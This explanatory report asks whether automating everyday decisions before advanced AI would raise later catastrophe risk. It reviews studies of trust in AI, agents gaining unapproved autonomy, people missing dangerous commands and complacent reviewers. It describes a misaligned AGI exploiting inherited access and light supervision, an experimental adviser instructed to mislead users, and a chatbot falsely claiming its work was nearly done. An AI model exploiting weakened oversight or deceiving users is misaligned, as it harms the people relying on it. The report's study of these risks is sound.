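# Would automating most everyday decisions before advanced AI arrives make a later AI catastrophe more likely?

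## What is the worry, and who raised it?

Decision automation is the use of software or AI to make or recommend a choice that a person would otherwise make. Route planners and spam filters do this, and so does a chatbot when someone asks it whether to take a job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or "advanced AI") is a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe, which here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. In December 2021, Michael St. Jules asked Ozzie Gooen whether automating everyday decisions makes such a catastrophe more likely. He asked in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited means.

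### Gooen's proposal and the comment on it

Gooen (2021), in *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?*, suggested that within about 30 years software might take over most of the decisions people now commonly make. He could easily imagine systems outperforming most people on their "top 10,000 decisions per year", perhaps after 20 years and $100 billion of engineering. He called these figures very rough and spent about five hours on the post.

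His examples include what to order from a menu, which job to take, which medical treatment to have, whether to accept a home loan from a pleasant salesperson, whether an acquaintance is angry or merely frustrated with something else, whether to emigrate, and whom a company should hire. He admitted that making any of these judgments superbly might well require AGI. But the software only has to do better than people do on their own, and they often agonize before making a mediocre choice. By 2021, people already left some decisions to satellite navigation, robo-advisers and junk mail filters.

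Gooen proposed automating many decisions gradually, starting at levels 1 and 2 of the scale that engineers use to grade self-driving cars and working up to levels 3 to 5. He did not explain what the levels would mean for decisions, but a weekly grocery order can illustrate them. At level 1, the software helps with one part of the job, such as finding the cheapest milk, and the shopper does the rest. At level 2, it fills the whole basket, and the shopper checks it and pays. At level 3, it orders and pays by itself in an ordinary week, but the shopper must be ready to take over if something unusual happens, such as coffee doubling in price. At level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, as long as the software keeps to groceries and a budget; if coffee doubles in price, it leaves out the coffee. At level 5, it does all of the household's buying in all circumstances. The important change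 for this report's question is between levels 2 and 3, when the shopper stops approving each purchase.

Gooen thought that this could be "great or terrible for humanity" and leaned towards great. He warned that large groups of people might become even less capable of making basic decisions, and that the world might grow too complex for society to steer. He also thought that machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data rather than just following rules a programmer wrote, would bring its own risks. Other methods, he thought, might therefore be preferable wherever a decision could be dangerous.

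Gooen writes in a footnote that once software takes over some decisions, people will probably spend their time on others, so automating most of the decisions they have now may be feasible even if automating every decision they will ever have is not. A society that had carried out his proposal would therefore still have many people making decisions, possibly including what to do about AGI.

In a comment on the post, St. Jules asked whether automating most everyday decisions before AGI arrives would make AGI catastrophes more likely, since people would trust AI more, use it for more purposes and "give it more options to break through". He also raised the opposite possibility, that after more work with weaker AI, people might "trust AI less and work harder on security", which could lower the overall risk. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, added that people who learned to get enough out of primitive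 AI might decide that they never needed AGI.

Gooen doubted that extra trust would be a major factor, but he granted that giving a dangerous system more options technically might be. He compared this to the internet, which opened a large line of attack for AI but also let people learn about and discuss AI safety. He guessed that the internet had been a good tradeoff overall.

He said very little about the possibility that practice teaches caution. He regarded it as outside his topic because people would automate decisions for the benefits, not to try out AI. His larger hope was that people who make better decisions in general would also plan better for AGI. Both arguments appear in the thread, in about a sentence each, but nobody there developed either one.

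### Trust, reliance, delegation and access

St. Jules's question is difficult partly because it combines several things that can change independently. *Trust* is a person's belief that a system will do what they want, and researchers measure it by asking people. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, which an observer can record directly. A driver who thinks poorly of her route planner but follows it because she does not know the town relies on it without trusting it much. If the town took down its road signs, she could come to rely on it more even while her trust in it fell.

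*Delegation* is giving a system the authority to act without approval for each step. *Access* is the range of accounts, money, data, tools and machines the system can use. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A spam filter acts without asking its user, but it has very little access because it can only move mail. An assistant that holds a customer's card number but must ask before every payment has considerable access and hardly any delegated authority. Most of the new concern is about *agents*, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, such as by running code, sending messages or making payments. They raise concern because their owners can easily give them a lot of both authority and access.

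The distinctions matter because trust by itself does no damage. The damage a dangerous system could do would depend on what it could access and whether anyone was checking it. A poll of people's confidence in AI doesn't measure either of these.

### The two arguments

If we spell out St. Jules's first suggestion, it becomes a chain of five claims:

1. Automation spreads first. Before AGI exists, software and AI come to make or shape most everyday choices.
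2. Use raises trust. The systems work well most of the time, and people who see this come to believe that AI will do what they want.
3. Trust widens delegation. People stop approving each step and connect the systems to more of their accounts and equipment. They also fall into *automation complacency*, which is checking a machine less carefully because it has usually worked.
4. The delegation passes to a later system. When developers release something much more capable, people install it where the old system was, with the same permissions and the same light supervision.
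5. Wider access makes catastrophe likelier. If the later system has aims that its users do not share, or if somebody malicious directs it, it has more ways to do harm and fewer people watching.

The counter-argument begins from the same spread of automation:

1. Use exposes failures. Everyday decisions often provide *feedback*, which means that people learn soon afterwards whether the advice or action was right. Now and then there is also a *warning incident*, a visible failure that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt people to take more care.
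2. Failures lower trust. People who have seen a system go wrong expect it to go wrong again.
3. Lower trust brings checks and security spending. Users demand approval steps and spending limits, companies pay for monitoring, and governments may write rules.
4. The precautions are still there when AGI arrives, and they work well enough against it to leave a dangerous system fewer openings.

St. Jules did not state the last of these claims, but the counter-argument fails without it, because precautions that people drop before AGI arrives, or that stop only clumsy systems, would not reduce the risk. The counter-argument therefore depends on caution carrying over from weak systems to a strong one, just as the worry depends on permission carrying over.

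The worry could still hold if people didn't trust AI, because they may delegate decisions to it anyway. A firm that replaces its purchasing staff with an AI agent to save on wages gives the agent more access, whether or not anyone at the firm thinks it is reliable. Gooen roughly conceded this shorter argument, from automation directly to access, when he played down trust but allowed that more options might matter. Evidence of falling trust would therefore weaken St. Jules's version of the argument but not refute it.

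The two arguments are compatible. A bank could connect AI agents to more of its accounts and double its security budget in the same year. Its overall risk would then depend on which change had the larger effect.

The worry is correct only if catastrophe is more likely when people have automated most of the everyday decisions they make today before AGI arrives than when they have not. Showing that a widely connected AGI would be dangerous does not establish this, because AGI might be dangerous in either case, and people who had not automated those decisions beforehand might hand over a great deal as soon as it arrived.

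### How much people have handed over by late 2026

Ordinary software has long acted on its own in narrow jobs. A spam filter that deletes mail without needing approval, for example, is already at roughly level 4. The newer systems cover far more kinds of decisions, but so far people mostly use them for advice.

Much of that advice concerns the choices on Gooen's list. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, started from a random sample of a million conversations from March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 6% of these the user asked what to do in their own life. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of such requests, work and careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they could not reach or afford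 a professional. The transcripts end with the conversation, so they don't show how many people followed the advice, and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public.

ChatGPT has far more users, over a billion according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Outside work, they use it most for what the company calls "asking", or seeking information and clarification. At work, they are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to use it for "doing", which OpenAI defines in *Signals individual data* (2026) as wanting the chatbot to produce an output or perform a task. "Doing" need not involve delegating a decision, since a person who has ChatGPT draft a letter still decides whether to send it.

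The same caution applies to a Stanford study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic, which supplied the data, reports that more than half involved people "delegating consequential tasks to AI", meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, 56% of the conversations that contained a task to act on were consequential or high-stakes. It also reports that the person led the work in about 72% of conversations, and that people used only about 13% of the high-stakes output without changing it. Most of this is advice and drafting, which is level 2 at most. Claude itself classified the conversations, and the Stanford researchers could not read them to check the results.

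A small number of users may come close to letting an AI's advice decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for exchanges that risked distorting a user's view of reality or leading the user to act against their own values. According to Anthropic, such exchanges are rare but becoming more common, and they most often involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions.

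AI acts for people less often than it advises them, and the best figures on this come from shopping. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* reported an estimate by Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, that AI would influence 21% of the world's online sales in the week ending on Cyber Monday 2026. AI agents complete far fewer purchases themselves. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites data from Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, which found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of all purchases. The two companies measured different things, and Salesforce's number is a forecast that rests partly on market assumptions, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain. In shopping, at least, most everyday choices are nowhere near being automated in late 2026.

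Agent purchases are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent orders in late November as in the previous year's peak season. It included only orders that an agent carried through from finding the product to paying for it, and it covered only Forter's own network of merchants. Forter sells services to online shops. But Coin-Turk reports that agents' spending through one digital wallet, Stripe's Link, rose 95% between the previous Friday and Black Friday, while by Adobe's count all online retail spending in the United States more than tripled. Agents also made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, but these were only about five cents each.

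Shoppers seem more willing to take AI's advice than to give it access to their money. Salesforce surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, of whom 31% had tried a personal agent and 8% had let AI buy something for them. In the survey, 74% said they trusted AI recommendations, but 73% were not ready to trust an agent with their card details (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Salesforce*, 2026). Among people who already used a personal agent, 9% gave it unrestricted access to their financial information, while 36% had set up a separate credit card just for the agent. These habits may not be universal, as the payments company Global Payments reports that 39% of shoppers in China have bought something through an agent.

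Retailers restrict access too. Reuters, in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), gave Meta's agent Muse $200 and asked it to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse operated at level 2, making suggestions and asking for approval before it completed a purchase. It bought five presents but, according to etailment's *Meta Muse* (2026), failed eleven times at the checkout. Amazon blocked it entirely, citing concerns about how it handled customers' passwords and account data, and Walmart required a login that Muse could not get past.

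Barriers of this kind can come down quickly. On 24 November, four days after the test ended, Walmart announced that its customers could now shop through Muse. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026), customers can set spending limits for an agent, approve its purchases and check afterwards what it bought. A customer who stopped approving each purchase and relied on the spending limit alone would have moved from level 2 to level 3 or beyond.

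## Does everyday use of AI make people trust it more?

The evidence only partly supports the second step of the worry, that use raises trust. A good record can make people follow an AI's advice more readily, but many follow it readily before it has any record, and they become warier only when they learn it has been wrong. Average trust tends to rise slowly over days or weeks of use. In American opinion polls, however, use has grown quickly since 2024 while most measures of trust have stayed flat or fallen slightly.

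### Muir's stages

An older theory of trust in machines fits the worry well. In the 1980s, Bonnie Muir proposed a "hierarchical stage model" in which people trust a machine a little at first, trust it more each time it does its job, and come to trust it with a wider range of jobs. They withdraw that trust when it fails. For example, someone with new accounting software might check every invoice for a month, then one in ten, then all of them again after the software pays the wrong supplier.

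The theory supports the counter-argument equally well, because failures reduce trust just as successes build it. Whether trust rose overall would depend on how often the machine failed and whether anyone noticed.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, argue that chatbot users do not build up trust slowly. In a Google-funded study, they used video diaries and two-hour interviews in people's homes and offices to study 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Enthusiasm surged early, and later failures, even serious ones, did little to reduce use.

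One participant, referred to as Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors in her small business. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her escape a religious cult, and one lost presentation mattered little by comparison. Sal, a medical student, received investment advice based on an invented figure. He was no more cautious afterwards, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

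Sal relies on the chatbot without trusting it, much like the driver who follows a route planner she thinks poorly of. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such users weigh what AI lets them do against the harm its errors might do, rather than tracking how reliable it is. Need also seems to matter. The participants with the least settled lives tended to use chatbots for the widest range of sensitive matters. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called hers an advisor and a "big sister".

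These interviews do not refute Muir. The researchers recruited only daily chatbot users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. That would make failures look less damaging to trust than they are. Beacock and colleagues also accept that the stage model has described people's behaviour with older automated decision systems. They report that some heavy chatbot users don't fit it.

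### Four experiments on taking advice

Interviews cannot separate the effect of an AI's record on trust from the effects of everything else in a person's life. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the record by deciding in advance how often an adviser would be right.

In each of their four experiments, people first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser established a track record in the first four rounds by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth round it always disagreed with the participant,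 and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

The first experiment had 123 American students, who learned the correct answer after each round. In the last round, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had been right in all four earlier rounds, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been right in none. Even 61% is more than the 40% or so that random switching would have produced, given that the last question was the one each student felt least sure about.

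The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference. The figures for the three kinds of adviser were 90%, 88% and 89%.

For the third experiment the researchers made the last round much harder for the adviser. They chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer. They also assigned the 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. About half of the students held conversations with the adviser, with these results:

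| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% switched | 21% switched |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% switched | 48% switched |

Without feedback, slightly more students followed the adviser with the terrible record, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35). The result suggests that students could not tell which kind of adviser they had, not that they preferred bad advice.

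The 67% is the most worrying number here because these students all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback had correctly taught students in their group that the adviser was reliable, which made them more likely to follow its advice the one time it was wrong. Among students who had an equally good adviser but no feedback, only 38% made the same mistake. Jones and colleagues did not plan to test this comparison, but the difference is what someone who shared St. Jules's worry would expect.

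They instead emphasize their conclusion that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Their main evidence is the fourth experiment, for which they recruited 386 adults online. Of these, 263 made decisions with advice from either an AI or another participant, and all 263 received feedback. When people disagreed with the adviser in the first round, before it had any record, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to a human's. Over all five rounds, the figures were 83% and 65%. By the last round, 90% switched when the AI had always been right, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. A good record did not make people significantly more likely to switch to a human adviser's answer.

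The planned test found that the rise from 83% to 90% was not significant. But the AI was right more often in the first-round disagreements than in the last-round ones, which raised the starting figure. When the researchers compared rounds in which it was equally likely to be right, reliance rose from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Another way of making the correction gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). A good record therefore seems likely to increase reliance modestly, though a bad record reduces it by more, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

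The comparison with human advisers doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust other people. The researchers didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as a person's and much more likely to contain mathematics. The human advisers were ordinary participants, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. Some of the AI's advantage probably came from better arguments. In the third experiment, students who received only a one-line hint from an AI without reasons followed it in 17% of final rounds, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation.

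The experiments also show that people may follow an adviser they don't trust. After the first experiment, students rated their likelihood of following the never-right adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it. In the second, students sensed that the always-right adviser made fewer errors than the never-right one, but followed both equally. People also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation. People who mistake sabotage for honest error may notice every failure and still take the wrong precautions.

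These results come from single sessions of short chats about quiz questions. Most participants were students in their early twenties, and none were rewarded for correct answers. People deciding whether to have an operation may check the AI's advice more carefully, but they may also have fewer ways to check it.

### How often everyday life provides feedback

If feedback makes people wary of a bad system, how wary they become depends largely on how often they get it. Diners who let software choose their meal know within the hour whether they liked it. Drivers who follow a route planner know when they arrived, but not whether another road would have been quicker. Someone who takes a job on a chatbot's advice may need years to judge the advice, and will never see how a different job would have gone.

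Jones and colleagues make the same point about advice on money, diet and careers, where results come late and have many causes. The truth about a quarrel between people may never come out. People already ask Claude what to do about such matters. The counter-argument starts from the claim that use exposes failures, which is weak for this kind of advice but stronger for shopping agents, because users can see when the wrong coat has arrived.

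People often don't change their stated trust in an AI, even when they promptly learn whether its answer was right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked through 30 problems in grammar, travel planning and understanding images. In each round they saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then used a slider from 0 to 100 to state how likely the AI was to be right in future. After 67% of the rounds, this number did not change. Some participants may have learned nothing, and others may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider, but the data are not enough to tell these apart.

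To judge how far people ought to have moved, the researchers used a standard rule from probability theory. It treats someone's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations, *S*. If the person begins by thinking that the AI is right with probability *p*, and then sees *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the new belief should be

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Suppose someone believes an AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten observations. One correct answer should raise their estimate to 9/11, or about 82%, while one wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. A wrong answer therefore lowers trust four times as much as a correct one raises it. But if the AI really is right 80% of the time, correct answers are four times as common, so on average the person's trust stays the same.

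Over all rounds, people changed their stated belief only about half as much as this rule recommends. In the rounds where they changed it at all, they did so by almost exactly the recommended amount, although Biswas and colleagues warn that picking out those rounds afterwards may make people's reasoning look better than it was.

The rule suggests a better version of the worry's second step, in which use raises trust when a system does better than its user expected and lowers it when the system does worse. People who expect a chatbot to be nearly always right, as many of Jones's participants seem to have done, therefore have less trust to gain than sceptics do, and a lot to lose. If AI improves faster than people revise their expectations, even experienced users could keep finding it better than they expected.

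### Trust over days and months

Studies that follow people for longer mostly find small increases in trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students at a Californian university who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, an AI that helps write software. About half had never used it. The students answered questions about trust before and at the end of a lecture on Copilot, during which they tried it on a small task, and again after using it for a ten-day project.

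At the end of the lecture, 49% of the students said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a further rise and 37% a fall. The students' average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15 on a five-point scale, but neither increase was statistically significant.

The project left some students trusting Copilot more and others trusting it less. The first group mostly mentioned correct code, while the second mentioned incorrect code or said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do what it could not. On average, the students continued to disagree with the statement that they believed Copilot's output even when they were not certain it was correct. They had unusually good feedback, because it is usually obvious when a program doesn't work. They had also just heard an instructor explain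 Copilot's strengths and point out its errors, and there was no comparison group, so Shah and colleagues cannot say how much of the change came from use.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had a much larger sample and covered a subject on which feedback is poor. The researchers paid 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They mainly wanted to compare chatbots that knew something about the user with one that did not, but several changes appeared in every group. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 of a point per session, or roughly half a point over the study. Their stated readiness to act on its advice rose by about a third of a point. By the end, they felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

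Five days is too short to find out whether advice on repairing a friendship was any good. Participants came to rate the chatbot as more competent, but they did not rate its replies as more appropriate, which looks more like familiarity than learning from results. This is some of the clearest support for the worry's second step, but about a tenth of those who began dropped out, possibly including some who disliked the chatbot. Every group used AI, so part of the rise in competence ratings could have come from answering the same questionnaire five times. Akbulut and colleagues also tested only advice on relationships.

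Evidence on changes over months is weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times in about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In the last survey, participants got the hardest of four mathematical problems right only 48% of the time, but their confidence in their answers was about 35 percentage points higher. They were less confident that they could prove the answers correct. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, who were not all the same people, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The study is at most weak evidence that people can come to use AI every day while doubting that they could catch its mistakes.

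### What the polls measure

Polls have far larger samples and cover years instead of days. Three of them track Americans' use of AI, or their familiarity with it, alongside their opinions of it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which covers 5,119 adults whom Pew surveyed in February, 49% said that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in July 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Trust did not rise to match:

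| Poll | Opinion | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% |
| Gallup | Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
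| Rutgers | Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | about 46% (2024) | 46% |

The decline is smaller than it may look, because opinion had improved for two years before it fell back. Trust in businesses was still a little higher in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good had been 40% in 2023. The Rutgers researchers also drew their sample from an online panel and weighted it to resemble the population, which is less reliable than random sampling.

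None of this shows that using AI makes people distrust it. The polls compare national averages, so the people who started using AI may not be the ones who lost trust in it. About half of the adults in Pew's survey never use chatbots, and their opinions count in the averages. Worries about jobs can also shape people's views of AI, whether or not they use it. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

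Politics also affects trust in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, Rutgers found 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans confident. The national figure barely moved because the two changes cancelled out. If growing use were the main influence on this kind of trust, the two parties probably wouldn't have swapped places.

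Comparing users with non-users would not show whether using AI increases trust, because distrust may keep people from using it. In the full Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that non-users most often gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using AI, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Users might therefore trust AI more than non-users even if using it had changed nobody's mind. To measure the effect of use on trust, researchers would have to follow the same people for years or randomly choose who gets access to AI.

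The polls also ask about several kinds of trust, and one can rise without the others. A man might think that a chatbot gives sound tax advice, but suspect that its maker will misuse his data and expect AI to cost his daughter her job. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Americans still rated AI below people at all three tasks, but their opinion of its abilities had improved, while the share who thought it did more harm than good was almost the same in both years.

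The worry's second step depends more on whether people believe the system can do the task than on whether they trust the company that made it. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book a flight mainly wants to know if it will book the right one. A fall in trust in AI companies is therefore weak evidence against that step, though it could support the counter-argument if it led voters to demand stricter rules.

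Polls are a poor guide to how much people rely on AI, whichever kind of trust they measure. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a loan, a job application or a prisoner's parole without human supervision. But 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and they will go on using it whether or not they trust it.

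## Do people hand over more and check less as they get used to AI?

People who keep using an AI agent tend to let it do more without asking them, and trust is only one of their reasons. It is harder to tell whether they also supervise it less well. The best evidence comes from programmers, who use agents more than any other profession, and from drivers, whom researchers can film.

### How programmers supervise an agent

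Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action by default. Users who found this tedious could turn on full auto-approval, which moves them from level 2 of Gooen's scale to level 3 or beyond.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. The rise was gradual, and Anthropic thinks users were slowly coming to trust the agent.

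Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes; by early January, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, with no jumps when it released better models, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, around the time the number of users doubled and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

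Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. They may have intervened less because less was going wrong.

Anthropic also randomly sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

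### Less checking, or better checking?

These figures could mean that experienced users have become complacent after seeing the agent succeed many times, or that they have found a better way to supervise it, which is Anthropic's view. A user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse an action before it happens. Once she stops doing that, she has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Similarly, a manager might read every letter a new assistant writes, but a year later read only the ones to important clients.

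The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for Anthropic's view. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the largest share, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Few of these reasons are closely related to catching a dangerous action. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting.

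Interrupting an agent is also a poor substitute for approving its actions in advance when those actions are fast and permanent. A programmer watching an agent can stop it after it has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but she probably can't stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

Asking people to approve each of an AI agent's actions may not protect them much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

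The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that testers caught is consistent with complacency. But testers missed about 83% of these commands even early on, so most of their failures did not depend on long practice. Their own projects were not at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This supports the more favourable account, since a user who approves routine commands but questions the plan may be focusing her effort where it is most useful. But a sensible plan can still include a harmful command.

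*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, and so did those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents. Knowing about the problems evidently didn't make this group careful, though perhaps heavy users hear about more of them.

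Autonomy also varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If developers were moving their checks to where they mattered most, we would expect each of them to allow much more freedom on some tasks than on others. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues recruited developers through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, so they may not be typical.

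### The limits of Anthropic's figures

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents do more. For privacy reasons, its staff could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude made many of the classifications. Anthropic checked some of these by hand and found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human oversight are probably lower than the published ones.

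Nearly half of the actions in the sample were software work. A programmer can often find a mistake by running the program, so she may be able to check less without losing much. Anthropic warns that people may shift to this kind of supervision more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Another weakness of comparing new and experienced users is that people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. They may have liked autonomous agents from the start, while people who had bad experiences may have quit. Some of the difference between 20% and 40% could therefore come from who stayed, even if few individuals changed their habits.

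Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoided this problem by following the same people over time. They studied 400 reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone else checks before the project adopts them. Each reviewer had handled at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects during 2025. The reviewers approved 30% of these requests in the first half of their reviews and 37% in the second half. Their comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

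Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who were only updating their opinion of the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and all the main agents received updates during 2025. Better code would have led to more approvals and fewer comments.

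Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written code more thoroughly than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. This is compatible with Yu's result, since reviewers could start out stricter with AI and relax later. The same paper also cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review.

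### Complacency at the wheel

Automation complacency is a failure to look, whereas *automation bias* is psychologists' term for following a machine's bad advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of error the machine makes. A driver shows automation bias if she follows a route planner's instruction to go the wrong way down a one-way street. She shows complacency if she has stopped watching for cyclists when her car's warning system fails to detect one.

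Jones's students showed automation bias when they gave up right answers because an AI argued for wrong ones. Complacency matters more with agents, because an agent with authority to act may never offer advice for its user to judge. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the automated one competes with the others for their attention. Someone who answers email while an agent works is in that position.

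Drivers of partially automated cars supervise automation every day. These "level 2" cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo with a level 2 system called Pilot Assist and recorded how often the drivers handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

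After a month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. These numbers come from a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. IIHS recalculated the results after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video. With only ten drivers, the exact ratios mean little, but both behaviors clearly became more common.

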